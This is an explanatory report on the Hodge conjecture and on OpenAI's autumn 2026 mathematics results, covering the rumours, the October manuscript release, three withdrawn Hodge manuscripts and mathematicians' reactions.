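# OpenAI and the Hodge conjecture in autumn 2026: what was produced, how, and how it was announced

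## What the Hodge conjecture says and what would settle it

The Hodge conjecture is an open problem in algebraic geometry, the part of mathematics that studies shapes defined by polynomial equations. Every such shape has a topology, roughly its pattern of holes, and contains smaller shapes defined by polynomial equations of their own. Each smaller shape determines an element of a particular kind in the topological description of the larger one. The British mathematician William Hodge asked whether all elements of that kind arise from smaller shapes. Nobody has found a proof or a counterexample.

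Hodge put the question to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1950. Beauville's *The Hodge conjecture* traces it to an earlier work of Hodge's, but the theory behind it only goes back to the 1930s. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, with a million dollars for each. The conjecture reached the general news in September 2026, when Palazzolo's *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* reported on work at OpenAI.

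### From polynomial equations to Hodge classes

An algebraic variety is the set of solutions of one or more polynomial equations. The conjecture concerns varieties that are complex (their coordinates are complex numbers), smooth (they have no corners or self-crossings) and projective (they lie in ordinary space extended by points at infinity, and include any of those points they approach). A complex number has two real coordinates, so a variety of complex dimension n has real dimension 2n. An elliptic curve, for example, has complex dimension one, and as a real space it is the surface of a doughnut.

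Cohomology is the standard way to count holes. For each whole number k, it assigns to a variety X a vector space Hᵏ(X, ℚ) whose dimension is the number of independent k-dimensional holes. For the doughnut, H¹ has dimension 2, because one loop runs around the ring and another runs through the hole. The ℚ means that the coefficients are rational numbers (fractions). With complex coefficients, the space is written Hᵏ(X, ℂ) and has the same dimension but many more elements.

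With complex coefficients, differential forms, the expressions that one integrates, represent the elements of Hᵏ(X, ℂ). In complex coordinates z₁, z₂ and so on, a form is a sum of pieces, and a piece has type (p,q) if it has p factors such as dz₁ and q factors such as dz̄₁, where the bar stands for complex conjugation. Hodge proved that the cohomology of a smooth projective variety X splits in the same way, so Hᵏ(X, ℂ) is the direct sum of subspaces Hᵖ,ᵠ(X) with p + q = k.

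Let Z be a subvariety of X with codimension p, meaning that its complex dimension is p less than that of X. It has a class cl(Z) in H²ᵖ(X, ℚ). If Z has complex dimension m, only m independent dz's and m independent dz̄'s exist along Z, so a form of degree 2m with more of one kind than the other integrates to zero over Z. This balance between the two kinds carries over to cl(Z), which therefore always has type (p,p).

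An algebraic cycle is a formal sum of subvarieties with rational coefficients, for instance ½Z₁ − 3Z₂, and its class is the same combination of their classes. A Hodge class is an element of H²ᵖ(X, ℚ) that also lies in Hᵖ,ᵖ(X). So every algebraic cycle has a Hodge class. The full conjecture is the converse, which Pierre Deligne sets out as the official prize problem in Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles, *The Millennium Prize Problems*. In slightly more explicit terms:

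> For every smooth projective complex variety X and every p, each class in H²ᵖ(X, ℚ) ∩ Hᵖ,ᵖ(X) is the class of an algebraic cycle on X.

The rational classes can be pictured as points with fractional coordinates in the complex space. The classes of type (p,p) fill a flat subspace whose tilt depends on the equations of X. At a typical tilt, the subspace meets few of these points. The conjecture is that whenever it does meet one, the reason is an algebraic cycle.

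The words "rational" and "projective" are easy to overlook but essential to the conjecture. The rational condition appears in the ℚ and in the definition of a cycle. Hodge originally asked for whole-number coefficients, but Michael Atiyah and Friedrich Hirzebruch showed that this integral version is false. Steven Zucker published counterexamples to the version without "projective", using complex tori, which share much of the structure of projective varieties but need not be defined by polynomial equations.

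### An example with numbers

The smallest interesting case is the surface E × E, the set of pairs of points on an elliptic curve E. The curve E is the complex plane modulo a lattice, which means that two points count as the same if they differ by m + nτ, where m and n are integers and τ is a fixed complex number that is not real. Different values of τ can give different curves.

Let z₁ and z₂ be the coordinates on the two copies of E. The first cohomology of E × E has dimension 4, with basis dz₁, dz₂, dz̄₁ and dz̄₂. Milne (2022), in *Hodge classes on abelian varieties*, uses the general rule for such varieties, which is that the higher cohomology consists of products of first cohomology classes. Choosing two factors out of four gives six products, so H² has dimension 6:

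| Type | Products | Dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2,0) | dz₁∧dz₂ | 1 |
| (1,1) | dz₁∧dz̄₁, dz₁∧dz̄₂, dz₂∧dz̄₁, dz₂∧dz̄₂ | 4 |
| (0,2) | dz̄₁∧dz̄₂ | 1 |

The Hodge classes are the rational classes in the middle row. To find them, write z₁ = x₁ + τy₁ and z₂ = x₂ + τy₂ with real x's and y's. A rational class is then a combination

a dx₁∧dy₁ + b dx₂∧dy₂ + c dx₁∧dx₂ + d dx₁∧dy₂ + e dy₁∧dx₂ + f dy₁∧dy₂

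with rational coefficients a to f. It has type (1,1) exactly when its product with dz₁∧dz₂ is zero. Multiplying out leaves a single condition:

cτ² − (d + e)τ + f = 0.

Most τ are not roots of any quadratic equation with rational coefficients. For these τ, the condition forces c = 0, f = 0 and e = −d, which leaves three free numbers (a, b and d), so the Hodge classes have rank 3. The classes of three curves span them: the horizontal copy E × {0}, the vertical copy {0} × E and the diagonal of pairs (P, P). The first two have classes dx₂∧dy₂ and dx₁∧dy₁. The diagonal's class is the sum of those two plus dy₁∧dx₂ − dx₁∧dy₂, which gives the third independent direction. Van Geemen and Rapagnetta (2026) note in *Hyperkähler sixfolds, abelian fourfolds of Weil type and a Hodge class* that the rank is also three for A × A when A is a general member of the wider class of abelian varieties, the projective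 varieties that are also groups.

When τ = i, the condition becomes c = f and e = −d, which leaves four free numbers. The new Hodge class is dx₁∧dx₂ + dy₁∧dy₂. It also comes from a curve, because this E has an extra symmetry: multiplication by i carries the lattice to itself. (In equations, E is y² = x³ − x, and the symmetry sends (x, y) to (−x, iy).) The graph of the symmetry, the set of pairs (P, iP), is a curve in E × E. Subtracting the classes of the horizontal and vertical copies of E from the class of this graph leaves exactly the new class. Mathematicians say that such an E has complex multiplication. This occurs whenever τ is a root of a quadratic with rational coefficients, and the graph of multiplication by a suitable multiple of τ then supplies the fourth curve.

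So the conjecture holds for E × E, whether the rank is 3 or 4. This case is easy because the symmetry that produces the extra class also gives the corresponding curve. In higher dimensions, a symmetry can produce extra Hodge classes without any obvious corresponding subvarieties, and much of the problem's history concerns those classes.

### What mathematicians knew before autumn 2026

The oldest positive result is Solomon Lefschetz's theorem on (1,1) classes, which settles the case p = 1 on every variety, even with whole-number coefficients. Deligne sketches a proof by Kunihiko Kodaira and Donald Spencer. An integral class of type (1,1) has no (0,2) part, which is the only obstruction to finding a line bundle (a family of complex lines over X) with that class. The bundle has a meromorphic section, and the section's zeros minus its poles give the cycle.

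A duality between codimension p and codimension n − p then gives the case p = n − 1, and the cases p = 0 and p = n are trivial. No other cases remain in dimension three, so the conjecture is true for all smooth projective complex threefolds, as *A Survey of the Hodge Conjecture for Abelian Varieties* records. The first case these arguments do not cover is p = 2 on a fourfold.

John Tate proved the Hodge conjecture for all products of elliptic curves, which are abelian varieties, according to the survey in Stony Brook University's *Lecture 28*. Intersections of algebraic cycles are algebraic, so the conjecture holds for any abelian variety whose Hodge classes all come from (1,1) classes and their products. This does not cover every abelian variety, because in the 1960s David Mumford found an abelian fourfold with further Hodge classes in H⁴.

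According to Cao's *André Weil and the Hodge Conjecture*, Tate described the example to André Weil in 1965, and Weil saw that it belonged to a family. The construction starts with an abelian variety of even dimension 2n that has a symmetry acting as √−d, for a positive whole number d. The symmetry splits the first cohomology into two halves of dimension 2n. The variety is of Weil type if each half contains n directions of the dz kind and n of the dz̄ kind. Multiplying together all the directions in one half then gives a class of type (n,n). The two halves together yield a two-dimensional rational space of Hodge classes, called the Weil classes. Van Geemen and Rapagnetta explain that on a very general fourfold of this kind, the Hodge classes in H⁴ have rank 3. Products of (1,1) classes account for one dimension and the Weil classes for the other two. If a single nonzero Weil class is algebraic,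 all of them are.

This construction does not use subvarieties, which is why Weil, in the words Cao quotes, did "incline to disbelieve" the conjecture and tried to show that the cycles did not exist. That effort failed, but most efforts to find the cycles also failed for decades. Floccari and Fu (2025), in *The Hodge conjecture for Weil fourfolds with discriminant 1 via singular OG6-varieties*, describe the cases known until recently as sporadic, even in dimension four. Chad Schoen had proved the conjecture for d = 3, and for d = 1 with one value of the discriminant. The discriminant is an invariant that, together with d and the dimension, specifies a family of varieties of Weil type.

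Eyal Markman's *Cycles on abelian 2n-folds of Weil type from secant sheaves* (2025) proves the Hodge conjecture for abelian fourfolds using abelian sixfolds. Markman builds a sheaf (a generalization of a vector bundle) on a particular abelian sixfold, with a characteristic class that involves the Weil classes. The hard part is showing that the sheaf survives as the sixfold varies through its nine-dimensional family. Because it does, the Weil classes are algebraic on every sixfold of Weil type with discriminant −1, for every d. Letting these sixfolds degenerate into products of a fourfold and a surface shows that the Weil classes are also algebraic on fourfolds of every discriminant. Ben Moonen and Yuri Zarhin had already shown that little else remained to be proved in dimension four, so the conjecture follows for all abelian fourfolds. Van Geemen and Rapagnetta credit Markman with proving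 it for all abelian varieties of dimension at most five.

Floccari and Fu's proof for the discriminant 1 fourfolds uses six-dimensional varieties that Kieran O'Grady discovered and does not depend on Markman's sheaves. It also covers all powers A × A × … × A of these fourfolds. This does not follow automatically from the result for A, because a product can have Hodge classes that do not come from its factors, such as the class of the diagonal in E × E. *The Tate conjecture for powers of abelian fourfolds and the Hodge conjecture* (2026) treats powers of all abelian fourfolds with complex multiplication.

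Beyond this, the conjecture is mostly open. Abelian varieties are supposed to be among the easier examples, but *McMullen's Curve, the Weil Locus, and the Hodge Conjecture for Abelian Sixfolds* (2026) discusses sixfolds to which Markman's theorem does not apply, and describes algebraic Weil classes there as out of reach of current methods.

### Four results that a headline can confuse

A proof of the full conjecture has to work for every smooth projective complex variety and every p. Deligne gives a simple-sounding example, the diagonal in X × X. Its class splits into components by degree, and each component is a Hodge class, but for a general X nobody knows whether the components come from cycles. Deligne attributes the lack of progress in this area to a lack of methods for constructing interesting cycles. A reader of a supposed full proof should therefore look first for a new way to construct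 cycles, or for an argument that makes one unnecessary.

A proof of a special case establishes the same statement for only some varieties or some classes. Markman's theorem is a major example, and OpenAI's documents also concern special cases. *Rigidity, flexibility, and a sign error* (Lekili and Sheridan, 2026) discusses three that claimed to prove cases of the conjecture: one on Weil classes on certain abelian eightfolds, one on products of K3 surfaces (a much-studied family of complex surfaces) and one on particular classes that link K3 surfaces to abelian varieties. OpenAI withdrew all three because of an error. Even if they had been entirely correct, the full conjecture would still be open. A title such as "The rational Hodge conjecture for products of K3 surfaces" states this limited scope accurately, but a headline that dropped the last five words would imply a result about the full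 conjecture.

Outsiders may find it harder to distinguish related statements from the Hodge conjecture, because many have similar names or use the same objects. The Tate conjecture also concerns which cohomology classes come from cycles, but it replaces Hodge's condition with one about symmetries of number systems. Deligne proved that Hodge classes on abelian varieties are "absolutely Hodge", which means they share an important property with the classes of cycles, but this is a weaker condition than being the class of a cycle. Milne explains that another open problem, the Lefschetz standard conjecture, would imply the Hodge conjecture for abelian varieties, which is only a special case of the prize problem. Experts can also confuse these results briefly. Cao relates that when Benedict Gross described a result adapted from Weil's ideas, Deligne asked whether Gross had proved the Hodge conjecture.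 Gross, who was still looking for a thesis topic, had proved an identity between periods, which are integrals of algebraic forms.

A counterexample would be one smooth projective variety and one Hodge class on it, with a proof that no algebraic cycle has that class. Candidates are plentiful, and Weil supplied families of them half a century ago. But nobody has a way to rule out every cycle on a given variety, because subvarieties can have arbitrarily high degree and the coefficients can be any fractions. A search that finds no cycle therefore doesn't prove that none exists. *突发！OpenAI又拿下一个千禧年难题* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, mistakes where the difficulty lies when it presents a counterexample as the natural opening for AI on the grounds that a single example is enough and a machine can search by brute force. The counterexample would also have to hold with fractional coefficients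 and on a projective variety, since Atiyah and Hirzebruch already found classes that fail with whole-number coefficients, and Zucker found failures on spaces that are not projective.

Only a proof of the full conjecture or a counterexample would settle the mathematical question. A counterexample might not earn the full prize, because Clay's rules let the institute's scientific board judge whether it effectively resolves the problem or whether the conjecture survives with some exception excluded. In the latter case, the author may get a smaller award.

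### Agents and Lean certificates

An agent is a running copy of an AI model that works through a task over many steps. It tries an idea, runs a program or writes out an argument, looks at the result and decides what to do next. For the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours and released a 166-page paper along with code in Lean. Lean is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check each step. A proof that passes is called a Lean certificate. The check is far stricter than a human referee's, but it only establishes that the theorem follows from the definitions as typed. A person still has to confirm the statement match, meaning that the theorem in Lean is the same as the original problem. Stating the Hodge conjecture in Lean is itself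 serious work, because it requires correct definitions of cohomology, the splitting into types and the class of a cycle.

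## What OpenAI said about the conjecture, and when

OpenAI has not announced a proof of the full Hodge conjecture or a counterexample to it. The expectation that it soon would arose during ten days in September 2026 from a mix of a vague company statement, a news report and a lot of hearsay. OpenAI did write papers that claimed to prove special cases of the conjecture, but it withdrew them.

### A remark about an unnamed problem

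On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. About two days later, the company told The New York Times that it was making progress on another Millennium Prize Problem. 凤凰网 reported the remark in Chinese shortly after 1 a.m. Beijing time on 11 September (early afternoon on 10 September in New York). According to that report, OpenAI had made substantial progress within the past five days and was considering how to publish the results prudently. OpenAI did not name the problem.

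Later that morning 凤凰网 ran a second account of the same remark, in which the period was five years, not five days, and OpenAI was preparing to publish. The two periods differ by one character in Chinese. Five days is more likely, since slow progress over five years would hardly have been news that week.

The difference between weighing and getting ready matters more, because a company that is weighing how to publish has not promised to publish anything. "Substantial progress" could also describe a full solution, a special case or a promising method that later fails. Still, OpenAI's statement is the firmest item in the September record, because the company made it in its own name. The headlines of the two articles went well beyond that statement. One described OpenAI as solving another Millennium problem within five days, and the other said success was already assured.

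OpenAI had reason to choose its words carefully. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that the company had taken up a method for Navier–Stokes after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at its rival Anthropic. OpenAI denied having seen that work, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In a comment that the programmer Willison (2026) reposted on 9 September, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first, so mathematicians have an incentive to keep promising ideas to themselves.

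The Hodge rumours began within two days of that comment and put specialists in a similar position. Anyone working on the conjecture that month had nothing to read and had to guess whether a solution already existed.

### How the problem acquired a name

The claim that the problem was the Hodge conjecture circulated as hearsay before any newspaper reported it. 凤凰网's first article described the identification only as the latest news. Its second was based on a post on the social network X claiming that OpenAI had almost finished verifying a result on the conjecture. Both articles also repeated a rumor that Anthropic was close to settling the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a Millennium problem about elliptic curves.

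On 17 September The Information, a technology news site, published Palazzolo's report that OpenAI was close to solving the Hodge conjecture. Chinese outlets carried the story the same evening. Jiemian News (2026), in *OpenAI据报接近解决又一“千禧年大奖难题”*, reported that OpenAI employees expected a solution soon. Twenty minutes later DoNews (2026), in *OpenAI接近攻克千禧年难题霍奇猜想*, added that the company was planning the announcement carefully to avoid another public quarrel like the one over Navier–Stokes. The DoNews item is machine-written and carries a disclaimer to that effect. Both pieces probably draw on Palazzolo's report, so the three amount to one piece of evidence.

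That evidence shows only that people at OpenAI thought a solution was near. Their opinion deserves some weight, because the company had just solved one Millennium problem and its staff could see work that nobody else could. But "close" is a forecast, and it could be wrong, because a single missing step may contain the whole difficulty and an error can turn up after a proof seems finished.

By 20 September some of the coverage no longer included this caution. Antipov (2026) published an article on the Russian site SecurityLab under the headline *Учёные тратили на это всю жизнь, а ИИ-модель справилась за смену* ("Scientists spent their whole lives on this, but an AI model managed it in one shift"). Antipov wrote that the main question was now whether mathematicians would accept the result, although no result was public.

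Another rumour was that OpenAI had found a counterexample. Cao opens the essay on Weil with hearsay that the company may very well have constructed one, and gives no source. The second 凤凰网 article makes a counterexample sound likely by asserting that past research leans towards the conjecture being false, but later describes mathematicians as sharply divided, with some convinced that it is true. The post on X, as the article reports it, mentioned only the "verification" of the conjecture, a word that fits a proof at least as well as a counterexample. The rumours therefore did not agree on whether OpenAI had proved or disproved the conjecture.

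### What OpenAI released on 6 October

Less than three weeks after Palazzolo's report, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, concerning 372 problems, in a public repository on GitHub, a website for sharing code. It announced them in a post titled "Sharing AI progress in mathematics". Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that we are entering a new age of discovery. Weijie Su, a statistician who works at OpenAI, compared the coming change in our idea of intelligence to the Copernican revolution. Both comments appear in 新智元's *数学大爆炸！OpenAI 一夜攻克722个数学难题，准黎曼猜想已被证明* (2026), a Chinese report whose headline wrongly gives 722 as the number of problems solved overnight.

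OpenAI calls each of these 372 items a "result family" because several manuscripts may deal with the same problem. The families cover 17 fields, according to a survey by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026). Besides the manuscripts, the repository contains an overview, Lean proofs for some results and a log of later corrections. Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

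OpenAI presents 63% of the 372 problems (roughly 235) as fully solved and offers special cases for another 27% (roughly 100), according to a count by Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) in *On mass-produced math*. They found a complete Lean certificate for 42% of the problems. 机器之心 puts the share of families with some Lean at about 60%, presumably because its figure includes Lean proofs that cover only part of a result. In the repository's introductory README, OpenAI cautions that results without a Lean proof may contain errors, as Chen (2026) noted in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*.

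OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). So the company published nothing on about nine in ten of them. A list that long may well have included the Hodge conjecture, although OpenAI's interest in the problem in September would have been reason enough to try it separately.

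Reviewers who went through the collection found that OpenAI had come close to solving two of the Millennium Prize problems but had solved neither. The Straits Times' reprint of The New York Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) opens with an AI-generated summary that also says the release settled no Millennium problem, though a machine-written summary is weak evidence by itself.

One of these is the Riemann hypothesis, which places all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers, on the line with real part 1/2. Mathematicians had long known that these zeros lie in the strip between real parts 0 and 1, but they had never ruled out zeros in any part of it with a fixed width. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has real part above 7/8, and the proof has a Lean certificate. By symmetry, none has real part below 1/8 either. A quarter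 of the strip is therefore free of zeros, as Leech and colleagues explain, but the prize problem is to show this for all of it except the central line. The manuscript's title uses the term "quasi-Riemann hypothesis" for this weaker result.

The other is the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which relates the rational points on an elliptic curve (those whose coordinates are fractions) to the behaviour of a certain function at a single point. Every elliptic curve y² = x³ + ax + b with rational a and b has an infinite family of "quadratic twists" dy² = x³ + ax + b, where d is any whole number not divisible by a square greater than 1. According to 机器之心, OpenAI claims the conjecture's full formula for almost all the twists of every such curve, in two result families without Lean proofs. "Almost all" allows infinitely many exceptions, as long as they make up a vanishing share of the twists.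 Since any particular curve could be an exception, the result falls well short of the prize problem even if the proof is right.

These near misses are results 002, 003 and 006 in OpenAI's numbering, and the press led with the quasi-Riemann result. A proof of the Hodge conjecture, or a counterexample, would have been bigger news than any of them, and it is hard to imagine OpenAI leaving readers to find it in a list of 372.

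### OpenAI's papers on the Hodge conjecture

The company did produce manuscripts on the conjecture, namely the three withdrawn ones that Lekili and Sheridan discuss.

One manuscript dealt with Weil classes on certain abelian eightfolds, which have type (4,4) in H⁸. Eightfolds are the next case after Markman's sixfolds because Weil's construction only works in even dimensions. The obstacle is the same one that kept the fourfold case open for so long.

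Another concerned products of K3 surfaces. The product S × T of two K3 surfaces is a fourfold whose fourth cohomology has dimension 486. H²(S) and H²(T) each have dimension 22, so pairing a class from one with a class from the other accounts for 484 of those dimensions. A Hodge class in this part amounts to a linear map from H²(S, ℚ) to H²(T, ℚ) that respects the splitting into types. Products of a curve on S with a curve on T give some of these maps. The others require surfaces in S × T that are not products of curves, and there is no general method for finding them.

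The remaining manuscript was about classes that link K3 surfaces to abelian varieties. The best-known link is a construction by Michio Kuga and Ichiro Satake, which uses the second cohomology of a K3 surface to build an abelian variety. That variety can have dimension 2¹⁹, or 524,288. The construction provides a Hodge class that links the abelian variety to the surface, but not a cycle that represents it.

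The three manuscripts do not help the story about a counterexample, since each claimed that the conjecture holds for the classes in question. (A counterexample could still exist elsewhere.)

These manuscripts may well have been part of the October release. The Chinese portal Sina filed 新智元's report on the release under the keywords "Hodge" and "Abel", which would fit papers on abelian varieties. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs from the repository by 10 October. There are also three Hodge papers, but the matching number is weak evidence that they were the ones withdrawn.

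### Which problem did OpenAI mean in September?

Palazzolo's report makes the Hodge conjecture the obvious candidate for the unnamed problem, but not the only one, because OpenAI later published partial results on three other Millennium problems. On 26 October it released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a prize problem, as Dan Kagan-Kans explains in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). The other half, the "mass gap", is to prove that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero.

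| Problem | What OpenAI published | Fit with the remark of about 10 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hodge conjecture | Claims of special cases, later withdrawn | The Information named this problem a week later, but no full result followed |
| Yang–Mills | Existence of the theory in four dimensions | Half a prize problem is substantial progress, but the publication came more than six weeks later |
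| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer | The formula for almost all quadratic twists, without Lean | Also substantial, but the September rumours connected this problem with Anthropic |
| Riemann hypothesis | No zeros with real part above 7/8 | Also substantial, but the manuscript bears the date 30 September |

Publication dates rule out little, because OpenAI had said it was still deciding how to publish, and a manuscript's date may differ from the date of the discovery. The remark to The New York Times and Palazzolo's report could also concern different problems, and no public source settles the matter. OpenAI had partial results on several Millennium problems by the end of October, so it may have been working on more than one of them in early September.

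If the problem was Hodge, the simplest explanation is that OpenAI had proved one of the special cases, or believed it had a route to the full conjecture that later failed. If it was Yang–Mills, the X post made a true claim but named the wrong problem, and Palazzolo's sources were describing a different project. The Hodge explanation requires fewer coincidences, but the theorem that eventually appeared favors Yang–Mills.

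### The advice OpenAI received, and what it did with it

Mathematicians had told OpenAI in August how they wanted it to announce results. According to 新智元, which relies on reporting by Wired, the company invited 40 leading mathematicians to a closed meeting and asked them how the field should respond if AI surpassed humans throughout pure mathematics. OpenAI hinted that its internal models had already solved more than a hundred open problems. Bryna Kra, a mathematician at Northwestern University, remembered a mixture of extreme excitement and extreme fear.

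The mathematicians asked the company to stop announcing results through tweets and short blog posts. They wanted rigorous papers that followed academic norms, and time to digest and verify them.

OpenAI partly complied on papers. It released manuscripts with full arguments, not just a blog post. One is 199 pages long, and many have Lean proofs attached. But the manuscripts do not name their authors, and OpenAI did not submit them to journals. The mathematician Henry Wilton complains about both in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses from the first days after the release. Wilton had only glanced at the papers, but found that their quality varied wildly.

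Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who has spent many years on the Unique Games Conjecture, criticized the writing more sharply. The conjecture implies that, for a large class of optimization problems, it is hard to approximate the best answer more closely than a standard method does. OpenAI's model proved it, with a Lean certificate. Moshkovitz called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", in a message included in *The Mathocalypse*, a blog post by her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (Aaronson 2026). She wrote that the citations were often irrelevant and that the argument used earlier work without explaining how it got around known impossibility results. Even if correct, a paper written this way does not do what the August meeting asked papers to do.

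OpenAI gave mathematicians hardly any time. It published everything at once and, according to 新智元, without warning. The dates in the repository suggest that the company was working until the last minute. The papers on the Unique Games Conjecture and several other computer science problems are dated late September. A paper on whether any algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions is dated 6 October, the day of the release. Its proof depends on two other new results from the same collection, and the paper on one of these is dated 7 October. Some of these dates may only mark a last revision, but no outsider could have studied the final versions before they became public.

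OpenAI's timing is defensible. By October the company had been hinting at unpublished results for two months, and Tao had described the harm that hints can do in a September comment. A slower release would have kept people working on problems that OpenAI had already solved, when they had heard only rumours of the solutions. The company could have avoided some of this duplicated work by publishing a list of the solved problems first and the papers in batches.

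Aaronson says that OpenAI released the results on the recommendation of its advisory group, and names the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten among the group's members. The Association for Human Mathematics criticises OpenAI in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), which Tao reposted as a guest post on his blog. The association points out that the same advisory group began its first statement by saying that AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models at all. In the association's view, OpenAI ignored this central premise and then used the group's name for legitimacy.

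Both accounts can be true. The same group could have advised OpenAI against producing such results and, once they existed, advised it to publish them. In that case, OpenAI disregarded the advice about testing but followed the advice about publishing.

### Reactions

The geometers Lekili and Sheridan responded specifically to the Hodge manuscripts. Most other public comments were about the whole release or about results in the commentator's own field.

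The collection contained Roman Sauer's own ideas. Sauer's favourite technique, used in a paper with Sabine Braun, replaces a geometric space called a manifold with an object from the theory of dynamical systems. OpenAI's model applied the technique to two problems that Sauer regards as being as far apart as they could be. In Proofs and Prompts, Sauer calls the solutions deeply creative and concludes that mathematicians should widen their idea of what they do, since retreating to supposedly human qualities would leave them with less and less. The example is a clue to how the model works, because it got new results by applying a known method where its inventors had not. Deligne's complaint about the Hodge conjecture is that known methods for constructing cycles are lacking.

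Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist, looked through the group theory section and found that it contained almost all of the field's major open problems. Wu had expected this to happen, but about a year later. Tim Santens had considered the quasi-Riemann result science fiction. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told The New York Times that a human who had done the same would get "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize for mathematicians under 40.

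The critics mostly accept that the results are impressive. Wilton objects that open problems are a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries and that gives the field its structure and long-term goals. Publishing hundreds of solutions in one day uses up much of that resource before anyone can prepare. Wilton also accuses OpenAI of withholding basic information about how it chose the problems and how often it failed. The figure of 4,000 attempted problems partly addresses the complaint about failures, but it does not show which problems the model failed on, which an outsider would want to know in the case of the Hodge conjecture.

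Henry Bradford worried most about young mathematicians, who need years of work before they can contribute anything and may no longer see a reason to do that work. Nestor Guillen, a visiting professor at New York University, likened the AI companies to gangsters, according to 新智元.

The Association for Human Mathematics objects to the work itself, complaining that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson finds this position untenable because anyone is free to solve mathematical problems, including a company that people hate, and because a ban would be unenforceable once ordinary subscribers have models this good. Aaronson also sees no argument from the Association that abstaining would benefit the public rather than mathematicians' careers. This is a strong reply to the demand that OpenAI leave open problems alone, but a much weaker one to Wilton, whose complaints about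 missing authors, missing data and the speed of the release would still apply even if everyone agreed that the company was free to try.

Aaronson shares some of that concern and wants mathematicians and computer scientists to press AI companies to behave better. On 7 October, Aaronson estimated that humans had so far understood almost none of the new proofs.

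## Which model was used and how it was run

OpenAI has explained in general terms how it produced the October release. An unreleased model attempted about 4,000 problems, and most of the published results came from one agent working from one prompt. There is no comparable public explanation of the company's work on the Hodge conjecture.

The general explanation probably covers the three withdrawn Hodge manuscripts if they were part of the release. TechSpot reported advances related to three of the five remaining Millennium problems, which hints that the manuscripts were included. The results on the zeta function and on elliptic curves account for two. The third could be Hodge, Yang–Mills or P versus NP (a problem about the limits of efficient computation). Hodge is the most likely, since OpenAI wrote three manuscripts about it and published its Yang–Mills proof only later.

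OpenAI's explanation is split between its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which never mentions the Hodge conjecture, and the repository's README, which has a section on how the model was used. Leech and colleagues draw on the README in their review.

### The model and the name "Aeon"

In the announcement, OpenAI credits the results to an unnamed "internal frontier model". Those words link to the company's page on the Navier–Stokes solution, which suggests that the same model did both, though OpenAI may only have wanted to show readers what kind of model it meant.

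On 6 October OpenAI was still working on how to release the model responsibly. It had already released GPT-6 Astra in the week of 8 September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. So the October model was none of these in the form customers could use, although it could have been a later version of one of them.

In August OpenAI published ten results that it credited to an internal version of Astra, which it described as its next major model. When GPT-6 Astra came out a few weeks later, Axios reported that the model had produced results in high-dimensional geometry, coding theory, group theory and several other fields. These are almost certainly the August results, which came from the same fields. The October model may also get a name when OpenAI sells it.

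The name "Aeon" comes from *OpenAI杀疯了！五天内再破千禧年数学难题，霍奇猜想也要被攻破了？* (2026), an article that the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 carried on 11 September. According to the article, OpenAI had finished training a new internal model about two weeks earlier, outsiders guessed that its name was Aeon, and it was far better at mathematics than Astra. Only one clause identifies the name as a guess. The heading above it presents Aeon as the model's code name, and the text below it uses the name as if OpenAI had confirmed it. The introduction also wrongly states that OpenAI had confirmed progress on the Hodge conjecture, when the company had confirmed only progress on an unnamed Millennium problem. This error makes the article poor evidence for the name, and OpenAI doesn't use "Aeon" in its announcement.

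The date in the article is more believable than the name. A model that finished training in late August would have been ready for the Navier–Stokes run, which OpenAI announced on 8 September, and for whatever the company hinted at on 10 September. If that hint was about the Hodge conjecture, the same model probably did the work. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

### One agent and one prompt

Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes Scientific American's report that, according to OpenAI, a single agent produced almost all of the results from a single prompt (the text a person gives a model at the start of a task). Dent's version uses "most" instead of "almost all", which would allow for many more exceptions.

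Taken at face value, this means that the agent worked with unusual independence for research mathematics, since no mathematician told it partway through that an approach was hopeless or that a lemma looked promising, and it did not divide the work with others.

How remarkable it is to get a proof from a single prompt depends on what the prompt contained. A prompt asking for a proof of the Hodge conjecture for Weil classes on a family of abelian eightfolds, for example, could be one sentence that defines the family and asks for the proof. It could also be several pages that explain Markman's sheaves on sixfolds, list the steps that fail in dimension eight and propose a repair, in which case a person would have supplied much of the idea. OpenAI has published the prompts for only ten results, so nobody outside the company can tell how much people contributed to the other 362 through their prompts.

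Some of the manuscripts also build on each other, including the proof about polynomial equations with solutions in fractions. Leech and colleagues add that four papers cite the new theorem on the zeta function. An agent given only a problem statement can't know what another agent has already proved, so either someone put the earlier results into the prompt, the agent could look them up, or people added the citations while editing the papers. Any of these is a reasonable way to do mathematics, but each would make "one agent, one prompt" a less complete description.

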